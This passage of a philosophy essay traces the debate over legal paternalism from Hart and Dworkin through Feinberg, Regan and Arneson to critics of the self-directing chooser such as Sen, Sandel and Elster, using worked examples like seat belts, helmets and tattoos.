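### Five ways a choice can mislead

Hart starts from Mill's objection that restricting the sale of drugs interferes with the buyer's liberty. He says Mill carried such protests to lengths that may now seem "fantastic". He suggests that if modern readers no longer sympathise with Mill, one reason is a general decline in the belief that individuals know their own interests best. Another is a growing awareness of factors that make an apparently free choice or consent count for less. Hart lists five of these factors but gives no examples, so the examples here are not his.

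People sometimes consent without thinking through the consequences. Suppose a woman guarantees her brother's business loan without realizing that the bank can claim her house if he fails. Her signature shows that she wants to help him, but it is little evidence that she would risk her house to do so. Others can usually fix this problem without overruling her, by explaining the document or giving her a week to think. Mill already allows for this kind of help in his example of the unsafe bridge.

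**Passing desires.** A man who has known his girlfriend for three weeks gets her name tattooed across his neck. He may understand exactly what a tattoo is, but he may stop wanting this one within a month, and it will last for life. Hart speaks of "merely" transitory desires, and the qualification matters because most desires pass and it is usually fine to act on them. Someone who goes dancing tonight makes no mistake if they don't want to dance tomorrow. A passing desire casts doubt on a choice only when the effects of the choice outlast the desire, which brings Hart close to Mill's exception for irrevocable commitments.

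**Clouded judgment.** A widower accepts the first offer for his house in the week after the funeral. Hart refers to predicaments in which judgment is *likely* to be clouded, so he is describing a type of situation. That is useful to a legislator, who can write a rule about situations but cannot assess each widower's judgment. The rule will also apply to a widower who has wanted to move for years and is thinking clearly.

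A gambler with an inner compulsion gives his bank card to a friend for safekeeping, then talks the friend into returning it and loses his wages. He may know his interests better than anyone, since he told his friend what they were and acted to protect them, but he could not control what he did next. His case shows that behaviour can be poor evidence of a person's interests, but it does not show that the person's judgment is poor. Someone who wants to help him might do best to follow what he said when he handed over the card.

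**Subtle pressure.** An elderly farmer signs his land over to a son who has never threatened him. The son has only sighed, visited less often and mentioned how much a nursing home costs. The farmer may sign even though he thinks the transfer is a bad bargain. Hart describes this pressure as too subtle to prove in court. Again, the farmer may know his own interests perfectly well. The danger comes from another person, so the case is close to the harm to others that Mill always allowed the law to prevent.

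Hart's list therefore supports less than his sentence about declining belief suggests, because only some of its five factors bear on the claim that people are the best judges of their own interests. Poor reflection and clouded judgment make people worse judges, and a passing desire can too. Compulsion and pressure mainly keep people's choices from reflecting their judgment. All five, however, weaken Mill's use of voluntary choice as evidence of what suits someone.

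The point about proof supports Hart's case more than he makes explicit. Suppose 100 men agree to bare-knuckle fights for money. Sixty were drunk or under pressure from a creditor when they agreed, but a court could prove this for only twenty. If consent counts unless someone proves a defect, forty men fight who did not freely choose to. If consent never counts, the law stops those fights but also stops forty men who knew what they were doing. The two groups are the same size, so the choice of rule depends on whether an unwanted broken jaw is worse than a lost chance to fight, which it is for most people. With a tattoo or a risky job, losing the chance could easily be worse.

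### The middle-aged man

Hart follows the list with the remark people remember from the passage. He suggests that Mill's fear of paternalism rests on a picture of a normal human being that no longer seems to match the facts. Hart says Mill gives this person "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man". Such a man has fairly fixed desires, and outside influences do not easily create artificial ones. He knows what he wants and what will make him happy, and he pursues it when he can.

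Each of these traits supports Mill's argument. If a person's desires are fixed, a choice made today will still suit them next year. If nobody has artificially stimulated those desires, satisfying them serves the person rather than an advertiser. Self-knowledge lets people use the special access to their own feelings and circumstances that Mill relies on, and steady pursuit of their desires makes their conduct a reliable sign of what suits them. Someone who lacks the traits may still be the best available judge, but Mill's reasons for thinking so are weaker. The phone user who asks for a block at noon and wants it lifted at midnight lacks at least one of these traits.

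Hart proposes only a small change to Mill's principle. Under it, the criminal law may still aim to prevent harm to others even when the victims consent to the harmful act or help to bring it about. Dworkin explains in a 1972 essay that Mill's "one very simple principle" is at least two: preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, and a person's own good never is. Hart widens the first to cover willing victims. His change would allow the state to punish someone who sells heroin to a willing adult but, as worded, not the adult who uses it.

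Hart's reasons support more interference than his change allows. A man who buys heroin in a clouded moment is in the same state of mind whether he injects it himself or a dealer does it for him. If that state justifies interference, it is hard to see why a second person has to be present. Hart may have thought it worse to punish the victim than the supplier, which is sensible, but he does not say so. The legal scholar Pope counts Hart among the supporters of hard paternalism but notes that he never carefully defended it. Pope also quotes an earlier critic who found no "full-blown doctrine" in Hart's remarks.

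Whether Hart belongs in that group is open to argument. All five conditions are reasons to doubt that a choice was informed or voluntary enough, and a soft paternalist can accept every one. But under the rule about assault, consent doesn't count even when none of the conditions applies. The bare-knuckle case suggests that a legislator may adopt such a rule for soft paternalist reasons, because courts cannot tell free consent from unfree consent. The rule will still override some entirely free choices.

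### Is the portrait fair to Mill?

Chapter III of *On Liberty* describes people who are nothing like Hart's middle-aged man. Mill complains that his contemporaries ask what is usual for people of their position and income, rather than what they would prefer or what would suit their character. He adds that they never think of wanting anything that custom does not already favour, so they are not even choosing custom over wishes of their own. They "like in crowds", and by never following their own nature they end up with no nature to follow. For Mill, having desires of one's own is a fairly rare achievement.

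Mill's rule does not require such people either. Ten (1980) points out in *Mill on Liberty* that the rule covers anyone in a society whose members can improve through free and equal discussion, and that Mill does not require a very high level of this capacity. Mill thinks all the nations that concern him reached that level long ago. His chapter V examples of the bridge and the poison label also allow for some of Hart's conditions.

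The portrait is therefore unfair as an account of what Mill believed about people. This does not rescue his argument, and in one respect chapter III undercuts the argument from knowledge in chapter IV. If people want only what is customary, they may learn little from their special access to their own feelings beyond what their neighbours do, and someone who has never asked what would suit them is not obviously well placed to know it.

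His best reply is that custom affects outsiders too. The public that would overrule a conformist also taught him to conform, and it would impose more of the same custom. People left free may at least try something else and find that they like it. This defends the rule against interference without claiming that people know their interests well. It works best against a majority with conventional tastes and has much less force against a doctor who declines to prescribe morphine.

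Hart and Mill therefore disagree less about what can go wrong with a choice than about how often it does. Mill treats clouded and uninformed choices as exceptions to a general presumption, while Hart thinks they are common enough to change what we should presume. Hart doesn't say how common they are, and he cites no experiment, survey or clinical finding. His wording is also cautious. He says that Mill's picture "perhaps" underlies Mill's fear and that it "seems" not to fit the facts. A decline in the belief that people know their interests best doesn't show that the belief is wrong, because opinion can shift without good reason. Psychologists only later measured how the conditions on Hart's list affect real choices.

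Even plentiful evidence that people choose poorly would not show that others would choose better for them. Hart never asks whether legislators, judges or doctors would do so, and several of his conditions affect them as well. A parliament can pass a drug law in a panic, after little reflection and under pressure from newspapers. Hart's narcotics example is stronger than his argument on this point, because the law he describes allows some adults to take the drug and leaves the decision partly to a doctor who has examined the patient and knows what the drug does. A prescription therefore partly answers Mill's complaint about general presumptions. The rule about assault involves no such individual judgment, but serious injury leaves nearly everyone worse off, so a general presumption is fairly safe there.

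### From health to morals

Devlin responded in 1965 in *The Enforcement of Morals*, which collected a revised version of his lecture and six others. He argued that once Hart had let the law protect people from themselves, he could not separate their physical welfare from their moral welfare. Mill had excluded both, since his rule says that a man's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason for compulsion. Hart allowed compulsion for people's physical good, so he needed a reason to keep excluding it for their moral good.

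Addiction shows why this is difficult. A law against heroin protects the user's lungs and veins. It also protects the user from becoming someone who lies to friends and lives for the next dose, and many supporters of the law care at least as much about that. Whether the damage is physical, psychological or moral depends partly on what a person's interests are. A hedonist counts the loss of character as a harm only so far as it makes the user's life less pleasant. Someone who holds an objective-list theory of well-being may think it bad for a person to become callous or dishonest even if they enjoy it, and can then say that a law against vice benefits the people it restrains.

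Some philosophers still accept this conclusion. *Enforcing Morality* (2023) defends moral paternalism and a form of legal moralism, but rejects Devlin's reliance on the morality a society happens to hold. Laws would have to be justified by critical morality, the principles by which we judge a society's accepted moral code. This makes the position more respectable than Devlin's, because a legislator cannot defend a ban by pointing out that most people find the conduct disgusting. But the legislator still has to be right about which ways of life are bad for people, and the rest of the population bears the consequences of any mistakes.

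Heta Häyry later made a sharper objection, which aims at Hart's premise rather than at his categories. She agrees with Hart that paternalism is sometimes justified and that legal moralism never is, but says that he held the right view for the wrong reasons. If the state may overrule people because, for psychological reasons, they do not know their own interests best, then in her view nobody who accepts this can reject legal moralism. One can spell the worry out as follows:

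1. The law may override a choice because people often misjudge their own interests.
2. The causes of misjudgment are general, and they affect choices about sex at least as much as choices about drugs.
3. People may therefore misjudge whether their sexual conduct is good for them.
4. A moralist who believes that the conduct is bad for them may override their choice on the same ground.

The step about sex is hard to deny, since passing desire, clouded judgment and subtle pressure all seem common in love affairs. Häyry would instead base the case against moralism on Ten's view, which permits control only when a person's ability to make decisions is temporarily diminished, and never merely because of the choice's consequences.

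The best reply on Hart's behalf is that evidence of poor judgment removes an objection to interference but doesn't supply a reason for it. Even if a man's choice to sleep with another man was hasty, the state still needs a reason to think the choice was bad for him. In the assault case the reason is a broken jaw, which the victim would recognise as bad whatever he thinks of morality. In the case of private sex, Devlin offered the disapproval of right-minded people and a supposed danger to society, neither of which is an injury to the man. So the last step of the argument needs a premise about what harms people, and Hart can reject that premise.

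Hart also argues that laws restricting sexual behaviour cause a special kind of misery, because sexual impulses are a recurrent part of daily life and suppressing them can affect a person's whole emotional balance. A paternalist who counts this misery will find that a law against homosexuality harms the people it is meant to protect far more than a law against assault does, since few people feel a comparable daily urge to be assaulted. Many of the men whom Wolfenden's proposal would have freed had also known for decades what they wanted, so their desires were as settled as those of the man in Hart's portrait.

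This reply defeats the claim that Hart's premise leads inevitably to legal moralism, but it makes the result depend on who decides what counts as harm. That was risky when Hart wrote, because the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A legislator in 1963 who wanted to protect gay men from themselves could have cited psychiatrists rather than religious authorities, and could have argued that a disordered man's wishes show inner compulsion, one of the conditions on Hart's list. Separating harm from immorality would not have stopped that legislator, but Mill's distrust of outsiders might have, since it applies to experts who mistake a shared prejudice for knowledge of another person's good.

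## Does being mistaken justify being overruled? Philosophers after Hart, 1971 to 1988

Mill's argument from knowledge supports leaving people alone only when outsiders are bad judges of their interests. If a doctor plainly knew better in some case, the argument would give no reason to stop her, except that somebody has to decide which cases those are. From 1971, several philosophers asked instead why being right about a person's interests should entitle an outsider to decide for someone who is wrong about them.

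In *Paternalism*, an essay that first appeared in a 1971 collection, Gerald Dworkin points out that a utilitarian case against compulsion always depends on evidence, so it can support a presumption against compulsion but never an absolute ban on it. He thinks even the presumption is fairly weak, given some plausible assumptions about human psychology. If making a man wear a seat belt does less harm than letting him drive without one, a consistent utilitarian has to accept the compulsion. Mill's absolute language must therefore come from his other argument, that coercing an adult for his own good denies that he is an independent person.

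That argument seems firmer, but Dworkin thinks it allows some paternalism too. If the ability to choose is what matters, a restriction may sometimes be justified because it leaves a person with more choices than it takes away. He explains Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts this way, and the same reasoning could support a ban on a drug that ruins the mind. How much paternalism the argument allows depends largely on whether we should promote people's ability to choose, as we promote their health, or leave each choice to the person it belongs to. Dworkin leans towards the first view.

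### Insurance against oneself

Dworkin looks for a justification in consent. His clearest case is Odysseus, whose crew may keep him tied to the mast even if he sincerely changes his mind, because he asked them to guard against that. Similarly, voters may elect a government to raise taxes and halt inflation, then resent their smaller pay. In both cases people asked for the particular restraint, whereas hardly anyone has asked for a law against swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty.

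Parents restrict their children without being asked, and Dworkin describes these restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see the wisdom of them. Some philosophers extended this idea to adults, arguing that coercing an irrational man does not oppose his will because it only makes him do what he would do if he were rational. Dworkin, like Isaiah Berlin before him, thinks this obscures the man's loss of liberty. Ten, in a 1980 chapter that The Victorian Web reproduces, adds a doubt about later approval. If the people who interfere with someone also shape that person's values, he or she will come to approve of the interference. For example, this may be why a strict religious school has many grateful former pupils.

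Dworkin's own proposal relies on hypothetical consent. He argues that fully rational people, knowing that they sometimes panic, give in to temptation or misjudge risks, would take out "social insurance policies" against these failings by allowing lawmakers to restrict their liberty in certain limited ways. Even someone who expects to choose well ninety-nine times in a hundred may want this protection if the one mistake could kill them.

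The proposal's weakness is that nobody has actually agreed to the policy, so we have to work out what rational people would agree to. Dworkin admits that an argument about this may be a disguised argument about values. He suggests that anyone would want to protect their health, because people need it whatever else they want. But a Christian Scientist may think it more important to refuse a blood transfusion than to go on living. Such a person could rationally refuse a policy that includes forced transfusions, and a law that imposes that policy anyway relies on other people's values.

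Dworkin thinks people would want protection when making three kinds of decision. One kind is dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, especially if it damages the ability to choose later, as taking addictive drugs can. A decision must have all three features, so taking up chess does not qualify. Chess can be hard to give up once a person plays well, but it does not put their whole way of life at risk. Dworkin concedes that heroin might not seriously disrupt an addict's ordinary plans either if a cheap and adequate supply were available, so this reason may justify fewer drug laws than it first seems to.

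People make other decisions under extreme strain. Dworkin's example is suicide. He sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban, but thinks they would accept a compulsory wait. He also imagines a board, made up of a psychologist and a member the applicant picks, that must talk to the applicant but cannot refuse permission. Such a delay tests whether the decision will last and still leaves the choice to the person.

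The remaining kind involves dangers that people do not know about or do not take seriously enough. Dworkin compares three smokers. The first does not know that smoking one to two packs a day shortens life by 6.2 years, by Dworkin's figure, and needs only the information. The second knows this and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. A ban would help him do what he wants, though it would also restrict smokers who do not want to stop. The third knows the figure but gives it too little weight because the illness is decades away. Dworkin says that to justify restricting him, one has to show that he would quit if he weighed the risk accurately.

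### Two drivers without seat belts

Dworkin uses seat belts to distinguish two ways of going wrong, and admits to one of them himself. Like the gambler who hands his bank card to a friend, he judges correctly but fails to act on his judgment. He makes roughly the same calculation as everybody else and concludes that he should fasten his belt, but does not. He suspects that he knows the risk without really feeling it. A law requiring him to buckle up makes him do only what he already thinks best.

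Another driver knows the statistics just as well but says the nuisance of fastening a belt on every trip outweighs the risk. Dworkin thinks this judgment is irrational if the man is otherwise ordinary, with no taste for danger and no wish to be hurt. Dworkin expects it to conflict with something else in the man's calculations.

Suppose the man makes 1,000 trips a year and would pay five cents a trip, or $50 a year, to avoid the nuisance of wearing a belt, and that a belt lowers his yearly chance of death or crippling injury by 1 in 10,000. By refusing the belt, he values avoiding such an injury at no more than $500,000. If he also pays $200 a year for better tyres that lower the same risk by the same amount, he values avoiding it at $2 million or more. These valuations are inconsistent, but his mistake may be overpaying for tyres rather than refusing the belt. If he instead drives on cheap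 tyres and takes similar risks elsewhere, his choices are consistent, and he just minds belts more, or injuries less, than Dworkin does.

Dworkin also argues that after a serious crash the man would admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad. He probably would, but this proves little. Someone whose uninsured bicycle is stolen usually wishes they had insured it, even if the premium would have been poor value. Unbelted drivers who never crash have no such regrets, and there are many more of them.

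Ten distinguishes defects in a decision from its bad consequences. Ignorance, loss of control and undue influence are defects, and soft paternalism requires at least one of them. A driver who gives in to laziness and leaves his seat belt off arguably makes a defective decision. A driver who leaves it off because he hates seat belts does not, unless unusual values count as a defect, and Ten thinks they should not.

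Dworkin treats seat-belt laws as an easy case because a belt takes nothing away from driving, whereas a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a climber's life. In reply, Ten argues that we admire people who climb dangerous mountains or sail alone round the world, and so assume that they get enough out of it to justify the risk. When we cannot see the appeal of an activity, we assume that people get little from it. Some drivers may find belts a much bigger nuisance than we do.

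*A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) quotes a story that Jeremy Bentham had used to make a related point. A countryman who has hurt his eyes by drinking visits an oculist and finds him with a glass of wine. The oculist tells him to give up drink. The countryman remarks that the oculist's own eyes do not look too good, and the oculist replies that he loves his bottle better than his eyes. The oculist knows what drink does to eyes, but he cannot tell from that how much the countryman loves drinking.

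Ten's reply is more useful than a general distrust of outsiders because it predicts where they will go wrong. They should be least reliable about pleasures they do not share and most reliable about harms that nearly everyone minds. But his reply does not show that many unbelted drivers feel strongly about belts. If ninety in a hundred are like Dworkin, a law helps those ninety do what they already think best and overrides the other ten, and someone has to decide whether that is fair. Pope thinks we should judge such a law by its effect on everyone it governs, since a belt is very unlikely to save any particular driver. He defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, one of which is that people's interest in being free to do the thing is weak or irrational. He accepts that his conditions would justify a ban on cigarettes, partly because he thinks people have no strong interest in being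 free to smoke. Many smokers would disagree, and Ten distrusts this kind of judgment.

Dworkin had limited trust in lawmakers, and cited the history of American drug laws as evidence of their ignorance and ill will. He therefore put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, who must show what the harm is and how likely it is. They must also use the least restrictive alternative, even if it is expensive. If a dashboard buzzer were enough to make drivers like Dworkin fasten their seat belts, the state could not justify fining them.

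Dworkin adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." Taken as a literal ratio, this would rule out seat-belt laws if every unwilling driver counted as unjustly deprived of liberty, because the laws surely restrain far more unwilling drivers than they save. Dworkin can accept the laws only because he considers the loss of liberty trivial, which drivers who hate seat belts dispute.

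### Feinberg's sovereignty and his concession

Joel Feinberg wanted a test that did not require anyone to weigh another person's values. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) says it seems preposterous for the state to act as a permanent guardian on the ground that it often knows citizens' interests better than they do. He warns that if the state treats adults as children, they will in time become like children. He prefers to read Mill as giving each person sovereignty over their own life, like Britain's over its territory, including the right to be wrong. He finds it remarkable that Mill claimed to make no use of abstract rights.

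In 1971 Feinberg concluded that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. This test depends on how a person came to choose rather than what they chose. Feinberg observed that perfectly rational people can have desires that other rational people find unreasonable, just as great philosophers can hold doctrines that other philosophers find unreasonable. A strange wish is therefore poor evidence that someone is irrational in general.

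Feinberg developed his test of voluntariness in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists what makes a choice less than fully voluntary: coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, and lack of careful thought. Someone who reaches for the salt and picks up a shaker of white poison by mistake has not chosen to eat poison. Few choices are free of every defect, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and he sets a higher standard when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. For example, after three glasses of wine, a woman may be fit to decide to sing in public but not to sell her house.

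Pope argues that Feinberg stretches soft paternalism to cover laws that are really hard paternalism. The sliding standard does look open to this abuse. Suppose two people decide equally hastily, one to dye their hair and the other to refuse an operation. If we delay only the second, the reason is the harm, not the quality of the decision. But Feinberg has a fair answer: the size of the harm determines how sure we need to be that the choice is the person's own, and once we are sure, we have to let them act on it. Similarly, a bank asks for more proof of identity before a large withdrawal than before a small one, but does not judge how its customers should spend their money.

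Someone might still ask why we should stand aside if the choice is a bad one. Pope sets out four ways in which Feinberg thought a person's good might be related to their right to decide:

1. The two always coincide, and the right exists only because it serves the person's good.
2. They usually coincide, and when they conflict the person's good takes priority.
3. They usually coincide, and when they conflict the right takes priority.
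4. They usually coincide, and when they conflict we must balance them.

Anyone who thinks a person's good and their right to self-rule always coincide needs the best-judge claim to be true without exception. If the person's good takes priority, evidence that an outsider would choose better is enough to justify overruling them. If we have to balance the two, we must weigh that evidence against the loss of self-rule. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg gave priority to the right every time. His position therefore doesn't depend on the best-judge claim, because a person whose choice is voluntary enough may make it even if everyone else can see that it is wrong. He also held that no interference with a person's sovereignty is trivial, so he could not excuse a hard paternalist law on the grounds that it restricts people only slightly.

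Two years later, in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, Feinberg retreated from "bold liberalism" to "cautious liberalism". He now thought it too extreme to give paternalist reasons no weight. Pope takes this as a move to balancing, and notes that Feinberg never examined what followed from it. Feinberg called the concession trivial. He gave paternalist reasons very little weight and thought they would rarely, if ever, be enough to override a voluntary choice. So he would probably have decided nearly every case as before, but he could no longer dismiss a paternalist law on principle. If an opponent argues that wearing a seat belt is a tiny burden and a broken spine an enormous harm, a cautious liberal has to explain why the harm does not outweigh the burden.

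### The rider and his later self

Feinberg gives sovereignty to the person who is choosing now. Suppose young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Arneson reads Feinberg as holding that this likely regret gives the state no reason to stop them, because they are entitled to decide for their future selves.

In the 1970s Donald Regan questioned whether the person who takes a risk is the same person who later suffers for it. He considered a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and has a serious accident. Afterwards the rider is no longer the sort of person who would sacrifice his future for a small present pleasure, so on Regan's view he is a different person in the relevant respect. The earlier rider has therefore harmed somebody else, and even Mill would allow the state to prevent that, whether or not the rider misjudged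 his own interests.

One of Ten's objections concerns punishment. If a change in one attitude is enough to make a new person, several people may share one body at once, such as a reckless rider and a conscientious promise-keeper. Fining the rider would then also take money from the promise-keeper, who has done nothing wrong.

Ten's best objection is that if the accident kills the rider instantly, no later self ever exists, so the rider has harmed nobody else. The same is true if brain damage leaves him unable to form new values. Regan's argument would therefore let the state protect riders from lesser injuries but not from the worst ones. Ten adds that helmets could even increase the harm to others, because they turn some deaths into injuries that a later self has to live with.

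Suppose 100 crashes without helmets cause 30 deaths, 50 serious injuries and 20 slight ones, and that with helmets the figures are 10, 60 and 30. On Regan's argument the helmets have done more harm than good, because the number of seriously injured later selves has risen from 50 to 60, though almost anyone would call the change an improvement. Ten goes too far in calling this implication inescapable, since it would not follow if helmets cut the serious injuries to 40. Even then, the 20 lives saved would not count in the helmets' favour on Regan's argument, and saving lives is a large part of why people want helmet laws.

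Regan revised the essay as *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983) and said that he reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence. His example still shows how a choice can harm one's future self. A phone user who scrolls until two in the morning leaves his later self tired, and that later self had no say at midnight. But if the two selves are the same person, a law or an app that intervenes protects the user from himself and has to be defended as paternalism.

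### Arneson changes sides

Richard Arneson argued first for Mill's absolute ban on paternalism and later against it. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), he defends the ban against both Dworkin and Feinberg, and calls Feinberg's position "a very severe hedging" of it. In a sentence that Pope quotes, Arneson argues that prudence is one value among others, and that we have no more reason to impose it on an adult for his own good than to impose any other value. This is a problem for Feinberg's test, which discounts choices people make without careful thought, because some people like being impulsive.

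Arneson later wrote that he had defended something close to an absolute ban, "not very consistently or successfully". In the same essay he imagines a man who races his car on a foggy road, and uses the example to show that Feinberg faces two opponents. One would protect every uncoerced choice by a competent adult, however careless, and Feinberg's own comparison with nations supports this view. As Arneson points out, nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop its government from basing policy on demonstrably false theories. If personal sovereignty is like national sovereignty, it should protect ill-informed choices too. Feinberg could reply that a nonvoluntary choice is not really the person's own, but this reply suits the poisoned salt case much better than the driver, who is acting entirely in character.

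The other opponents are the hard paternalists, whom Arneson had joined by this time. He argues that any right can be infringed a little or a lot. A right to property, for example, covers even a spare shirt button. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates almost every detail of life both restrict self-rule, and he thinks it is fanatical to forbid both whatever the consequences.

Arneson also tries to isolate the paternalist reason for a law. He imagines hikers who go into the woods in hunting season without bright clothing, for the thrill, fully aware of the danger. Their insurance covers their treatment, and hunters who shoot one by accident feel no guilt. Nobody else loses anything, yet Arneson still finds a law requiring bright clothing obviously sensible. A harder case is a young man who wants to die over a passing disappointment, although he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's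 position protects even this decision if it is voluntary enough. Many people will doubt that it could be, but Arneson credits Feinberg with not using that doubt to avoid the problem.

These cases count heavily against an absolute right, but they do not show how much weight a non-absolute right should have. Arneson's argument from fairness is more relevant to that question. Through no fault of their own, some people choose worse than others and tend to have worse lives as a result. Paternalist laws may help these people a lot and offer little to good choosers. He concludes that anti-paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". However, bad choosers gain only if the laws are sensible, and good choosers will probably write most of them. If the two groups live very differently, Ten's warning about activities that outsiders do not share applies strongly.

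### The best-judge claim in recent work

Many philosophers now think the best-judge claim is too weak to rule out paternalism. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, reports that Jonathan Quong rejects it because other people can sometimes know better than we do about our ends as well as our means. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly goes further and defends coercion where people's choices undercut their own goals. If Turner is right that Mill's absolute rule depends mainly on the best-judge claim, the rule loses its main support.

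Sládeček tries to save Mill's claim for a narrow range of harmless activities. A stamp collector is the best judge of whether collecting stamps brings peace and joy, and someone who counts blades of grass for fifteen minutes a day is the best judge of whether it is calming. This is surely right, but it protects very little, since few governments want to ban such activities. The point also applies to most risky choices, although Sládeček does not claim this, because they too involve a pleasure that the person choosing is best placed to judge.

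Quong himself opposes paternalism on grounds of moral status, because he thinks it is presumptively wrong to treat other adults as though they lacked the moral powers that everyone shares. Jonathan Turner replies in *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) that a state can judge that it will do better *for* people without implying that it is better *than* them. He thinks the state's distance from citizens gives it an advantage here over paternalism between individuals. A friend who hides my cigarettes has formed a view of my character, but a tobacco law does not single me out. Mill saw distance as a disadvantage, because people who look on from outside do not know the particulars of a case. Both can be right, since an impersonal law may insult a person less than a meddling friend does and also suit that person less well.

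According to *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023), interference is easier to justify when it protects what the person really values than when it imposes someone else's values. By that standard, a seat-belt law is easier to defend to Dworkin than to the driver who hates seat belts.

The argument from knowledge still has defenders. *Why Libertarians Should Reject State Paternalism* draws on the economist F. A. Hayek, who argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy. It applies the same argument to planning another person's life, and adds that people often discover their own good only by experiment. This is a good reason to let people try different careers and hobbies, but not to let them drive without a seat belt, since they would learn nothing until they crashed. The argument also gives up part of Mill's claim that people know their own interests best, because someone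 who hasn't yet tried something may know little more about the result than a planner does.

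## Critics of the stable, self-directing chooser, 1977 to 2011

Hart aimed his remark about the "middle-aged man" at Mill, but later writers made similar complaints about liberal and economic theory in general. Economists commonly modelled a person as having one consistent ranking of all options. Liberal philosophers seemed to imagine someone who could step back from family, religion and upbringing and choose what to live for. Both pictures support the best-judge claim, because someone whose wishes are consistent and self-made should be able to report and act on them. The critics thought real people were less consistent and less independent than this.

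### One ranking with too many jobs

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen begins with F. Y. Edgeworth's 1881 statement that self-interest alone moves every economic agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of the people around him, whom he considered mostly "impure" egoists. Sen argues that one way later economists kept the assumption was to define utility in terms of choice. If a woman chooses x when she could have had y, they say she prefers x and assign x a higher utility. As long as her choices are consistent, she then maximises her own utility by definition, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant.

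Sen distinguishes two ways other people matter to our choices. If hearing about torture makes you sick, that is sympathy, because someone else's suffering lowers your own welfare. If hearing about it leaves you feeling no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains how to tell them apart when a choice happens to be best for the chooser. The person acted from commitment if they would have made the same choice even if they had expected another option to be better for them.

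The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up what they think should be done and describe what they actually do. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool." Suppose a nurse has $500 to spare. Paying off her brother's debt would make her happiest, a holiday would come second, and a gift to her colleagues' strike fund would do least for her. She gives to the strike fund because she thinks she owes it to her colleagues. An economist who sees only the gift will put the fund at the top of her ranking. If he also treats that ranking as a measure of her welfare, he will wrongly conclude that the gift was the best thing for her.

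An economist can reply that the ranking covers everything the nurse cares about, including her duties, and was never meant to measure her welfare. Sen later accepted part of this reply. Peacock reports that he came to think an extended theory of rational choice could accommodate sympathy. The reply is a good defence of a theory that predicts what people will do, but an economist who makes it concedes that people's choices may not show what is good for them.

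The nurse knows her interests but puts something else first. Sen's argument is mainly a problem for observers who infer interests from conduct. If the phone user lifts the midnight block to talk a friend through a bad night, the app's records will look the same as if the user had wanted to scroll. Sen's remedy, according to the abstract of *Rational Fools* (1977), is a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. A smoker, for example, may wish she had the preferences of someone who dislikes cigarettes. We can't infer that wish from her purchases, but she can tell us about it.

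### Ends that nobody chose from outside

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would agree to if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or aims. Michael Sandel, in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), objected that Rawls's theory requires people to regard themselves as independent of their circumstances. In a 1996 lecture, Sandel described this independent self as "unencumbered by moral or communal ties it has not chosen." For a farmer's daughter who grew up in a devout family, her parents' faith and her attachment to the land were already part of who she was by the time she could choose anything.

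Sandel's argument bears on self-knowledge as well as freedom. He thinks that working out what is good for me often means working out who I already am, and that a friend who knows me well may describe me more accurately than I do. If I only had to identify my strongest wants, I could do it alone. His view challenges the best-judge claim more directly than the point about upbringing does. But few outsiders know a person as well as an old friend does, and the person usually still decides whether the friend's description fits.

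Rawls replied in 1985 that he was describing people as citizens and had no theory of what the self ultimately is. We can reason as if we did not know our own aims without committing ourselves to a detached self, just as we can play Monopoly without becoming landlords. He allowed that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their faith or their loyalties, but argued that their rights should not depend on these attachments. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his life changed completely, but a just state would have left him with the same property and basic rights. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) defends Rawls along similar lines, arguing that Sandel confuses Rawls's account of moral persons with the hypothetical situation in which they choose principles.

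Rawls defends the right to decide against Sandel's objection by treating that right as part of citizenship. His reply does not support the claim that people know their own interests best. Because it concerns a society's basic institutions, it also gives doctors and relatives no direct guidance on when to defer.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka answered in 1989 that liberals need only hold that people can question any particular end while keeping the others, not that the self can exist without ends. The farmer's daughter can ask whether she still believes in God while taking her love of her family for granted, and later she can do the reverse. Some people could never bring themselves to question certain attachments, and a parent may be unable to consider abandoning a child. Kymlicka's position still holds if the law lets people reconsider their ends without requiring them to. However,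 people can revise an aim only if they can imagine an alternative to it.

Rawls also expected citizens with a fair share of resources to adjust their aims to what they can reasonably hope to get. Without that fair share, the adjustment looks much less healthy.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story in "Sour grapes", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Bernard Williams. He published a book, also called *Sour grapes*, in 1983. If policy aims to give people what they want, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not reach them. Elster called a preference formed this way an adaptive preference.

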